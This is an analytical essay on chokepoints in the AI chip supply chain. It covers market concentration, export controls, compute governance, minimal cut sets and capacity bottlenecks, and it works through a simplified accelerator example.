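# Chokepoints in the AI supply chain: cut sets, substitutes and how long control lasts

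## What AI systems are built from, and what a chokepoint is

Companies train and run advanced AI on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in large data centres. Few firms can make those chips, and fewer still can make the machines and components that the chipmakers need. Since 2022 the United States has restricted what China may buy from this supply chain. China has restricted exports of minerals that go into it. Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI want to regulate the technology by tracking its chips. These policies rely on the idea of a chokepoint, a place in the chain where one party can stop the flow to another. People use the word loosely, for any market with one big seller or any part in short supply, and then infer that whoever holds the chokepoint controls AI. Whether that follows depends on what goes into an AI system and who supplies it.

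### From chip design to data centre

The central product is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation that combines logic (the circuits that do the arithmetic), memory and packaging. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces the suppliers behind a typical accelerator sold by the American company Nvidia.

Nvidia's engineers first design the accelerator's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA), software that lays out and checks billions of transistors. The main sellers of EDA are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia then leaves the manufacturing to other companies. At the design stage, Nvidia competes with AMD, which also sells accelerators, and with Google and Amazon, which design their own. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing power ("compute") than any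 other company at the end of 2025 because of its in-house chips.

A factory, or fab, prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. It lays down a thin film, projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etches the pattern into the film, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. The projection step is called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. An older technique, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, prints through a layer of water. ASML makes most of the immersion DUV machines and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC reportedly used these older machines to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei phones, as Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. A fab also needs tools for deposition, etching and inspection, from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research,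 Tokyo Electron and KLA, and a machine of one class cannot do the work of another. Some of these tools have very few suppliers. In Lin's data, from around 2021, two Japanese firms supplied 96 percent of the machines that apply the light-sensitive coating.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced logic chips, though Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips and sits beside the logic chip, so that data arrive fast enough to keep that chip computing. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers were spending on chip components by the end of 2025.

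Advanced packaging joins the logic and the HBM on one thin silicon base, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC also dominates this step, with its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then build the accelerators into servers, and a data-centre operator networks thousands of them and connects them to a power supply. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

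*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and adds that all of them require skilled people. Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model, and better ones get more capability out of the same chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as earlier teams. But nobody can recall an algorithm after publication, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. People are easier to control than algorithms, since a government can refuse a visa, but it can hardly measure talent, and civil liberties limit what it may do to talented people. Hardware is easier to control than either because an accelerator sits in one building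 and whoever holds it can unplug it.

### Concentration, scarcity, dependence and exclusion

People often conflate four claims when they discuss chokepoints: that few sellers supply a market, that the input is in short supply, that a buyer cannot do without a particular seller, and that someone can shut that buyer out. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Concentration is the easiest to measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the usual gauge in competition law:

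HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the market share of seller i. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent, roughly those of the three HBM makers, give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

| Layer, as of July 2026 | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
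| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The gallium row is not strictly comparable with the others because it counts countries rather than firms. The country count is often more useful for questions about embargoes. Akimitsu's index for developers of frontier models (the most capable models) was around 490 in 2025. The same kind of data grouped by nationality gave about 5,500 in the first part of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

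Gallium shows that a concentrated input need not be a scarce one. The metal is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common, and it has no deposits of its own. What other countries lack is the plant to recover it. China's dominance was nearly as complete in 2020, when the index stood at 9,401, but the price outside China rose sharply only after Beijing imposed export licensing in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Even then price was not the main danger. As Akimitsu points out, if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a small percentage rise in its price raises that cost by θ times as much:

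∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip (an illustrative figure), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by a tenth of one percent. A chipmaker could easily pay that, but could not cope with having no gallium at all.

Electricity is scarce, but its buyers do not depend on any one seller. A typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and about 2,600 gigawatts of capacity are in the queue. Physics and slow permitting cause this delay, which holds up data centres but is not controlled by any company or foreign state. Marciniak adds that such shortages are often local, so a developer stuck in one region may find capacity in another.

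Countries can depend on infrastructure controlled from another country without that country being able to cut them off, as the internet shows. About 97 percent of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 cables, and much of the world's online activity passes through American companies and exchanges. The US government could compel those companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it order them to cut other countries off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which shaped most later writing on the subject, draws this contrast.

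### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue against a liberal view of globalisation in which dense economic ties spread power and make everyone vulnerable to everyone else. They start from network theory, which describes nodes (banks, cable landings, firms) and the ties between them. Real networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers connect to nodes that already have many connections, services often become more useful as more people use them, and central nodes learn faster than peripheral ones. This produces a few hubs that everyone else finds hard to avoid. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others.

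Farrell and Newman distinguish between a state watching what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") and denying others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the orders. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to act together.

Their main example of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank outside it could barely trade across borders. As long as they agreed, the United States and its European allies together had the jurisdiction and the laws to read the traffic and expel members.

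Farrell and Newman's argument may not fully carry over to chips. They call their two case studies a plausibility probe, and both concern communications, where each new user makes the network more valuable to the rest. An EUV machine does not become more useful when other people own one, and ASML's position comes from decades of engineering that nobody else has matched. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, therefore looks at individual products and separates chokepoints that arise from network effects from those that arise from technological advantage, localised raw materials or a dominant buyer. On this view, the same firm can sell one product that nobody can replace and another that customers can easily buy elsewhere. ASML fits this description fairly well, since it has no rival in EUV, while in Lin's data Japan held 43 percent of the market for "dry" DUV scanners, a simpler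 type that works without the water layer.

### A test for true chokepoints

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Edward Fishman (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations sets three conditions as a more practical test for a chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market. Substitutes must be unavailable in the short term. And the country using the chokepoint must be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little itself.

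Fishman has in mind a market share of about 90 percent for a chokepoint. The United States buys about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to most of the world. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, so a buyer cut off from Nvidia has very few alternatives.

Medical masks met the condition on share but not the one on substitutes. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, and stores ran out when China curbed exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. The same may be true of parts of the chip supply chain. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, but Lin reports that the technology is relatively simple and that five other economies also make them. Akimitsu treats a high index in the chip and mineral layers as proof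 of a genuine bottleneck, arguing that buyers cannot find substitutes, but the index does not measure whether substitutes exist.

Canada illustrates the last condition. It sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, so it is clearly dependent. But American refineries, power grids and carmakers need Canadian supplies, and by one estimate a 25 percent tariff would cost each American household about $700. Washington exempted most of the trade. China's position in rare earths is far more lopsided. It earned about $3.4 billion from exports of the elements and their magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of just one of them, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The larger figure comes from a model, and the comparison ignores possible American retaliation,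 but the gap is so wide that it would remain large even if the estimate were well off.

Fishman's 90 percent is more useful as a rule of thumb than as a threshold. The Strait of Hormuz, which Fishman considers the world's most important geographic chokepoint, carries only about 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied gas, but closing it in 2026 sent energy prices soaring because those cargoes had no other route. A market share is only informative once the market is defined, and that definition depends on what buyers could switch to.

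There is also a case for separating ability from willingness, since a state may be able to cut off a supply even when doing so would be ruinous to itself. In the stricter sense, a chokepoint is a cut (roughly, a set of suppliers whose joint loss stops the output) that one state, or a few acting together, can close against a chosen target. Fishman's condition about relative pain belongs to the separate question of whether closing it would be worth the harm to those who close it.

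### What depends on the answer

Export controls are the most immediate use of a chokepoint. In October 2022 and again a year later, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described the aim as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Such rules assume a dominant market share, but also enforcement abilities that the rules themselves do not provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these assumptions: that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power in the cloud.

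Chokepoints also interest military planners. *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes economic warfare as an attack on a rival's capacity to turn resources into military strength, rather than on its existing forces. If AI becomes an important part of that strength, the supply of accelerators becomes a target.

Other proposals would govern AI itself through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues, who made the first full case for this, argue that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable (training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power), excludable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules against reckless ones. Much of this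 needs only Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. A chip registry works if regulators know where the chips go, even if they never deny anyone a chip, so a supply chain could be narrow enough to monitor but still poorly suited to an embargo.

Later proposals are broader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and every subsequent step, along with EUV machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would also halt production at any fab that the regime could not track. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, provided production stays concentrated. These plans depend on much the same few companies: TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. The 2025 proposal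 acknowledges that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

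## Minimal cut sets: which losses stop production

A planner cannot tell from market shares whether production would stop if a particular supplier disappeared. Reliability engineers have worked on the same problem since 1962, when Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to study how the Minuteman missile's launch controls might fail. Engineers later applied it to aircraft and nuclear plants. To build a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. An analyst can treat a supply chain the same way, with suppliers in place of components and a halt in production as the unwanted event.

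### Dependency graphs and the structure function

The analysis starts from a dependency graph, a diagram of what each product needs. *Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution* (2012) gives the usual formal version. An AND node depends on all of its inputs, while an OR node depends on only one. An accelerator is an AND node because it needs logic, memory and packaging together. Its memory is an OR node if any one of several makers can supply it. The formal version simplifies real supply chains because it excludes loops, such as the one created by chipmaking machines that contain chips.

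Let xᵢ equal 1 if supplier i is working and 0 if it is lost. The structure function φ(x₁, …, xₙ) equals 1 if production continues and 0 if it stops. Restoring a lost supplier never lowers φ.

A cut set is a set of suppliers whose joint loss stops production. It is minimal if restoring any one member would restart production, and its order is the number of members. A minimal cut set of order one is a single point of failure. A path set is a set of suppliers that can keep production going even if all the others are lost. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) defines a path set as minimal if no smaller set inside it can keep production going, written as φ = 0 for every such smaller set.

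Either list is enough to reconstruct the whole function. *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic* (2021) sets out both versions for a road network. The system works if every member of at least one minimal path works or, equivalently, if every minimal cut still has at least one working member:

φ(x) = max over minimal paths P of (min of xᵢ in P)

φ(x) = min over minimal cuts C of (max of xᵢ in C)

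*Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) notes that each minimal cut shares at least one member with each minimal path, which is a convenient way to check hand calculations. Otherwise, the whole cut could fail while the path kept production going, and it would not be a cut.

### Why a surviving path can mislead

Much of the mathematics of cuts concerns networks that carry one thing, such as power or data, from a source to a destination. *Geometric properties of reliability polynomials* (Hassan, Udriste and Balan, 2018) describes the standard model, in which the system works as long as one unbroken path remains. The paper's bridge-shaped network has five links and four minimal cuts: {1, 2}, {1, 5}, {4, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Fast algorithms for finding the minimum-weight cut in such a network have existed for decades.

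Unlike a power grid, which can deliver the same electricity by different routes, a factory needs several different inputs, and a memory chip cannot replace a logic chip. Suppose six firms supply the parts and tools for an accelerator, and an analyst draws a chain of arrows from each firm to the finished product. Losing every memory maker would stop production, even if the paths through logic and packaging were intact. An analyst who looked only for a surviving path would miss this and conclude that production continues until all six firms are gone.

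Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019*, point out that for industrial control systems, the standard algorithms work on graphs with only OR nodes but can miss the logic of graphs that also have AND nodes. In their example, an actuator depends on a software agent, which needs the output of a second agent, b, and a reading from either of two sensors, a or c. Losing b disables the actuator, and so does losing both a and c. They score the effort needed to attack each component, with five for b and two for each sensor, so attacking both sensors takes less effort (four) than attacking b. A well-protected single point of failure may therefore be harder to disable than a cut set of two components.

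### A simplified accelerator

The simplified example below leaves out design software, most factory tools, servers and electricity, and treats every supplier as either fully working or lost. It also assumes that losing ASML would have an immediate effect, although a fab could keep printing chips for a while with the machines it already has.

- Accelerator = logic AND memory AND packaging
- Logic = TSMC AND ASML
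- Memory = SK Hynix OR Samsung OR Micron
- Packaging = TSMC OR a second packager

Let T stand for TSMC, A for ASML, K for SK Hynix, S for Samsung, M for Micron and P for the second packager. With AND as multiplication and OR as addition, the structure function is:

φ = (T·A) · (K + S + M) · (T + P)

In Boolean algebra T·(T + P) = T. If production needs TSMC anyway, then the requirement for "TSMC or a second packager" adds nothing. This rule, called absorption, removes P and leaves:

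φ = T·A·K + T·A·S + T·A·M

The three terms are the minimal path sets. To find the cuts, the analyst asks when φ fails. De Morgan's laws exchange AND and OR when a statement is negated, so, with T′ for the loss of TSMC and likewise for the others:

φ′ = T′ + A′ + K′S′M′ + T′P′

The last term drops out because T′ is sufficient without P′. That leaves {TSMC}, {ASML} and {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} as the minimal cuts. Each shares a member with each of the three paths, as every cut must.

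The second packager is in none of the minimal cut sets. It backs up TSMC's packaging, but losing TSMC would still stop production as long as TSMC is also the only source of logic. A government that paid only for a second packager might relieve a shortage, but it would not remove any single point of failure.

### How the cuts change

Now suppose that Samsung could make the same logic chips, also using ASML's machines. The logic node becomes (T + S)·A, and the failure expression becomes:

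φ′ = A′ + T′S′ + T′P′ + K′S′M′

TSMC is no longer a single point of failure, but it still belongs to two cut sets of order two. The second packager now matters because it would have to package Samsung's logic if TSMC were lost. ASML remains a single point of failure because both foundries depend on it.

Next, suppose that all three memory makers use a material from one company, H, which the analyst had overlooked. Each memory maker then works only if H does, and the memory node becomes:

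K·H + S·H + M·H = H·(K + S + M)

This adds {H} to the list as a cut of order one. Engineers would call the loss of H a common-cause failure. It is easy to miss in this supply chain because the three buyers are competitors and may not know that they share a supplier.

The analyst can also regroup the firms by country to study a blockade or an embargo. TSMC counts as Taiwan, ASML as the Netherlands, SK Hynix and Samsung as South Korea, and Micron as the United States. This example assumes that H is Japanese and the second packager is American. Each row of the table builds on the one above it, except that the last row changes the packager's nationality.

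| Simplified graph | Order one | Order two | Order three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {TSMC}, {ASML} | none | {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} |
| Samsung as second foundry | {ASML} | {TSMC, Samsung}, {TSMC, second packager} | {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} |
| Shared memory material | {ASML}, {H} | {TSMC, Samsung}, {TSMC, second packager} | {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} |
| By country, American packager | {Netherlands}, {Japan} | {Taiwan, South Korea}, {Taiwan, United States}, {South Korea, United States} | none |
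| By country, Taiwanese packager | {Netherlands}, {Japan}, {Taiwan} | {South Korea, United States} | none |

If the packager is American, losing any two of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States stops production. If the packager is Taiwanese, losing Taiwan alone stops it. The Korean foundry would then not protect against a blockade of the island, although it would still protect against a failure at TSMC alone.

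These country-level cuts assume that losing a country means losing everything made by firms based there. This is crude for firms with factories abroad, and a government may not have the legal power to stop its own firms.

### Computing cuts in large graphs

The cut sets for six firms are easy to find by hand. For larger graphs, a fault-tree program works through the nodes one at a time. At an AND node, it pools the inputs' cuts, because any one of those cuts stops production. At an OR node, it combines one cut from each alternative, because production stops only if every alternative fails. Finally, it deletes any set that contains a smaller cut.

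The lists add at AND nodes but multiply at OR nodes, which is why the number of minimal cuts grows so quickly. If each of the three memory makers could be stopped by any one of ten separate failures, memory would have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cuts of order three. With twenty failures each, it would have 8,000. If one of the ten failures were common to all three makers, the list would shrink to 730 (the common failure by itself, plus 9 × 9 × 9 combinations of the others), but the supply would be more fragile because that one failure could stop all three.

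In *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks*, Kieras, Farooq and Zhu (2020) run MOCUS, a fault-tree program from 1974, on an example graph of 25 components and find 53 minimal cuts. Ten of these cuts have a single member, and the average cut has about four.

The crudest approach is to test every combination of suppliers. A graph with n suppliers has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a trillion for 40 suppliers. *Fast-MCS* (Janardhanan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the minimal paths and converts them into cuts. In one of its examples, the paths are {A, B}, {A, D, E, F}, {C, D, E, F} and {B, C, D}. The program picks the element that appears most often, here D, and separates the paths that contain it from the rest. It repeats this within each group until no element recurs, then recombines the pieces and discards any set that contains a smaller cut. The result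 is five cuts: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, D}, {B, E} and {B, F}.

On communications networks of 11 to 40 nodes, this method was about 100 times faster than testing combinations for the smaller networks and over 1,000 times faster for the larger ones. Testing combinations ran out of time on three of the 13 networks. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. Janardhanan and colleagues find their paths by following links from a source to a destination, so for a factory, an analyst would first have to derive the paths from the AND and OR nodes. The program's second stage could then turn those paths into cuts.

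Many questions do not require listing every minimal cut set. Barrère and colleagues look only for the cheapest cut, and a laptop found it in under nine seconds for each of 80 randomly generated AND/OR graphs with 5,000 to 20,000 nodes. These cuts had between one and 27 members. Finding the cheapest cut is also hard in the worst case, and solving times sometimes differed greatly between graphs of the same size and composition. Even so, a lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent anyone from finding the weak points in the AI supply chain.

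Another shortcut is to list only low-order cuts. Brand, Haber and colleagues (2023) justify this for power grids and similar networks in *Cost-effective network robustness*. If every link fails independently with a small probability p, a given cut of order m fails with a probability of roughly pᵐ. At p = 0.01, that is one in a hundred for a cut of order one and one in a million for order three.

The number of cuts also matters. In a network shaped like a tree, every link is a cut of order one. Joining the nodes into a ring removes these single-link cuts, but then every pair of links is a cut. The number of pairs grows with the square of the ring's size, so a big enough ring is also unreliable.

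This reasoning suits fires and earthquakes better than embargoes. Fires are unlikely to stop three memory makers in the same week, but a few governments could stop all three on the same day. An analyst worried about deliberate action should not ignore a cut merely because it has three members.

### The weakest link in a complex supply network

Production can also collapse without the loss of any particular supplier. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2021), Elliott, Golub and Leduc model an economy of many small firms. Each product needs m customised inputs, and each firm has n potential suppliers of every input. A supply relationship works with probability x, which they call its strength. It may fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstanding about the specification. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier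 that can itself produce.

This is an AND of ORs, repeated at every tier. In a very deep supply chain, the share r of firms that can produce has to satisfy:

r = [1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ]ᵐ

Here xr is the probability that one supplier relationship works and the supplier is producing. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the n suppliers delivers, and it is raised to the power m because the firm needs all m inputs.

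With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the equation has a solution above zero only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.84. At that strength 79 percent of firms can produce, but at any lower strength none can. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice, and it appears only when production is complex. If each firm needs only one customised input, output declines smoothly as x falls and reaches zero at x = 0.5. The precipice also disappears if firms can buy their inputs on a well-functioning open market.

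The weakest-link result comes from a version of the model in which products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have. A product is "critical" if any further weakening of its producers' supply relationships would reduce its output to zero. If that happens, every product that depends on it, directly or through intermediate stages, also fails. If a group of products all depend on one another, either all are critical or none are.

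The result concerns products that are already at the precipice and inputs that are both customised and essential, so it does not mean that a chain is always as reliable as its least reliable supplier. The model also contains so many firms that no single one matters, which is close to the opposite of ASML's situation.

The role of the AND node carries over to the accelerator. If one essential input fails, plentiful supplies of the others don't help. The model also describes a danger that a list of cuts would miss. If new licensing rules made every relationship behind HBM slightly less dependable, all the suppliers would still be in business, so φ would still equal 1, but output might be close to collapse.

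Elliott and colleagues find that firms acting in their own interest can end up at the precipice, because each pays for its own backup arrangements while other firms share the benefit. A central planner would never choose that position. Their model does not estimate how close the chip industry is to the precipice.

### Concentration scores compared with cuts

Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, an alternative to cut sets for finding weak points. Dividing 10,000 by a layer's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 2.4 for HBM, 1.2 for packaging and one for EUV.

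The index does not measure substitutes, so whether a concentrated layer gives its suppliers market power depends on whether buyers have any. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that concentration alone is an unreliable sign of market power, but answers that each layer is a single, unavoidable step in building an AI system. This is an assumption about engineering that may hold for some layers and not others.

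Where it does hold and there is only one seller, a score of 10,000 corresponds to a cut of order one, so the two approaches agree. In all other cases they can disagree. In the original simplified graph, packaging has no minimal cut of its own, although its real-world score is almost twice that of memory. If the second packager took half the market, the packaging score would fall to 5,000, but TSMC could still stop production because it makes the logic. The index is calculated one layer at a time, so it gives no extra weight to a firm that appears in two layers. For the same reason, HBM would score 4,174 with or without the shared memory material, even though one small company could halt the entire supply.

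In Akimitsu's data, cobalt refining scores 6,241, well above HBM, even though cobalt has a substitute in electric-vehicle batteries. Batteries with cobalt-free cathodes grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025, so cobalt sits behind an OR node for much of the car industry.

The index does contain information that the structure function lacks. Suppose one memory maker had 98 percent of the market and the other two had 1 percent each. The score would be 9,606, compared with 3,333 for three equal firms. The minimal cut would be the same order-three set in both cases, but losing the dominant firm would do far more damage than losing one of three equal firms, because the other two could not quickly replace its output. The index is useful as a first screen for places where a single loss would remove a large share of supply. The analyst then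 has to establish whether buyers need that supply and whether anyone else could provide it.

### Centrality and substitutability

Network analysts often rank suppliers by centrality, a family of measures of a firm's position among its trading partners. The simplest is out-degree, the number of customers a firm supplies. In the original simplified graph, ASML and Micron have the same out-degree because each supplies one node, but of the two, only ASML can stop production by itself.

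*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) tests how much this matters in the car industry, using a commercial database of about 77,000 firms and 197,000 supplier-customer links. In the simulation, a customer that loses a supplier approaches up to three possible replacements each week, which can accept only if they have spare capacity. The customer fails if it runs out of time or candidates, and its own customers then lose a supplier.

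Rolf and colleagues compared two rules for deciding which firms could replace a failed supplier. The looser rule accepted any firm that shared a product with the failed supplier, even if the customer had never bought that product. The stricter rule accepted only firms that sold something similar to the lost product. The stricter rule cut the median number of candidates from about 31,000 to about 830. It also made the wave of failures that followed the loss of a well-connected supplier four to five times larger. Other assumptions about the missing data and about what counts as similar gave factors between 1.2 and 18, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

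They then ranked suppliers by the damage that followed their failure. Out-degree identified 18 of the 50 most damaging firms. A measure of downstream reach, which also counts customers' customers and the tier beyond, identified 20. An index that added substitutability identified 32. It adds up expected failures one tier at a time:

I_d(u) = Σ p_uv · (1 + I_{d−1}(v)), with I₀ = 0

Here p_uv is the probability that customer v fails if supplier u does, and d is the number of tiers still to cover. The 1 counts the failure of v itself, and I_{d−1}(v) adds the failures that v would cause. The probabilities varied with the number of alternatives to a product. About 30 percent of customers failed where it had the fewest, compared with about 4 percent where it had the most.

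Part of this finding is built into the simulation, because a simulated customer fails when it cannot find a replacement. The more informative result is that position alone missed 30 of the 50 most damaging firms. The fuller index also did better in a simulated regional shock modelled on Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Among firms the earlier experiment had not covered, it identified 30 of the 50 most damaging, while downstream reach identified 20.

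Position was much better at predicting which firms a regional shock would spread to. Failure rates predicted from position alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulated rates for firms outside the initial shock, and adding substitutability raised this only to 0.97. Centrality may therefore be adequate for estimating who is exposed to a disruption, but it is a poor guide to which supplier could cause one. Chip supply chains are more specialised than those for cars, so substitutability probably matters at least as much there, though the proportions are unlikely to be the same.

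### Unseen tiers and the choice of nodes

All these methods depend on knowing who supplies what. The car-industry database has no supply links for 44,244 of its 76,986 firms, and covers little beyond the carmakers' direct suppliers. Only 6.3 percent of the recorded links name the product supplied. Rolf and colleagues filled in the missing products by drawing at random from each supplier's product list, then tested this method on links whose product was known. The real products had a median of 147 possible replacement suppliers, while the randomly assigned ones had 623. At least on those links, filling the gaps at random made suppliers look easier to replace than they were.

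If the analyst leaves out an essential material, a cut goes missing and the chain looks safer than it is. Leaving out a company that could take over production makes a cut appear to have fewer members than it has, which can make an ordinary supplier look like a chokepoint.

Kieras and colleagues measured how much such mistakes can matter. In their 25-component graph, each component had a 5 percent chance of failing, and the whole system had a 40 percent chance of failing. Raising every component's probability by half increased the system's risk to 54 percent. One node near the top failed if any of its three inputs failed. Treating it as failing only when all three did reduced the calculated system risk from 40 percent to 14 percent, and leaving out that node and everything beneath it reduced the risk to 10 percent. Other errors hardly mattered, such as omitting one component further down,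 which replaced most of the list of cuts but changed the overall risk by less than half a percentage point.

This is one small artificial graph, but it supports their advice to get the structure near the finished product right before refining the numbers. For accelerators, that means establishing which inputs are essential and which firms could replace one another before estimating how likely each firm is to fail.

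The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the chain. Kieras and colleagues suggest splitting a component into its parts until doing so reveals no new suppliers. That rule suits a study of companies, but it can hide physical risks, because one company may own several plants that do different work. The simplified graph has a single node for TSMC, but someone concerned about fires would give its logic fabs and its packaging plants separate nodes. In the original version of the graph, the cuts would then be {TSMC's logic fabs}, {ASML}, {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} and {TSMC's packaging plants, second packager}, so the second packager would be a useful backup after all. Someone studying sanctions against TSMC would keep the single node, because sanctions would close both kinds of plant at once.

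## Capacity limits and why the bottleneck moves

The structure function allows only two states for each supplier, so it cannot describe a factory that runs day and night and still falls behind on its orders, as many in the AI chip industry do. A model of shortages must also include how much each supplier can produce. The bottleneck is the input that currently limits output, and it may not be the one a government could most easily cut off.

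### The bottleneck on the Soviet railways

The mathematics of capacity limits grew partly out of a secret study for the US Air Force, as Schrijver (2002) recounts in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*. T. E. Harris of the RAND Corporation and Frank Ross, a retired army general, wanted to help commanders predict how far bombing would reduce rail traffic from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, Harris and Ross (1955) divided the rail network into administrative districts and estimated how much traffic could pass between each pair of neighbouring districts in a day. Specialists usually treated a network as separate through lines, but Harris and Ross objected that trains might still get through by other routes even if bombers closed every one of those lines.

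The resulting model had 44 districts and 105 connections. To find the largest possible flow, they pushed as much traffic through the network as it would take, and sent the surplus back wherever more trains arrived than could leave. This method does not always find the largest flow, but here they could prove that it had. It gave a flow of 163,000 tons, and they found a set of connections with the same total capacity that separated the Soviet sources from the destinations. Schrijver notes that they labelled this set "The bottleneck" on their map. All the traffic had to cross it, so no timetable could have carried more.

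Two of their RAND colleagues, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, proved that the two numbers match in every network of this kind. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem:

maximum flow = min over cuts C of (total capacity of the links in C)

A network may have dozens of minimal cuts. The one with the lowest total capacity is the minimum cut, and that capacity is the most traffic the network can carry.

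Harris and Ross warned that the capacities were partly guesswork. People under pressure often get more out of equipment than its rated capacity. In one of their examples, a direct line between two towns carries 30 trains a day and a roundabout line carries ten. If the direct line were bombed, the railway might run 15 to 18 trains a day on the roundabout line, because the terminals in both towns can handle 40.

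### When every input is required

The theorem works well enough for rival makers of the same memory chip, whose capacities add up like those of parallel railway lines. For inputs that are all required, such as logic, memory and packaging, a simpler rule applies. If cᵢ is the available amount of input i and aᵢ is the amount that each accelerator needs, then output is:

Q = min(c₁/a₁, c₂/a₂, …, cₙ/aₙ)

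Suppose the industry has enough logic for 10 million accelerators a year, enough memory for 6 million, enough packaging for 8 million and enough electricity to run 9 million. It can put only 6 million into service, because memory is the scarcest input. The table shows, in millions of accelerators, what happens as these amounts change.

| Situation | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Power | Output | Bottleneck |
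|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | Memory |
| Logic falls by 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | Memory |
| Memory rises to 9 instead | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Packaging |
| Packaging then rises to 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Memory and power |
| Logic then falls by 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | Logic |

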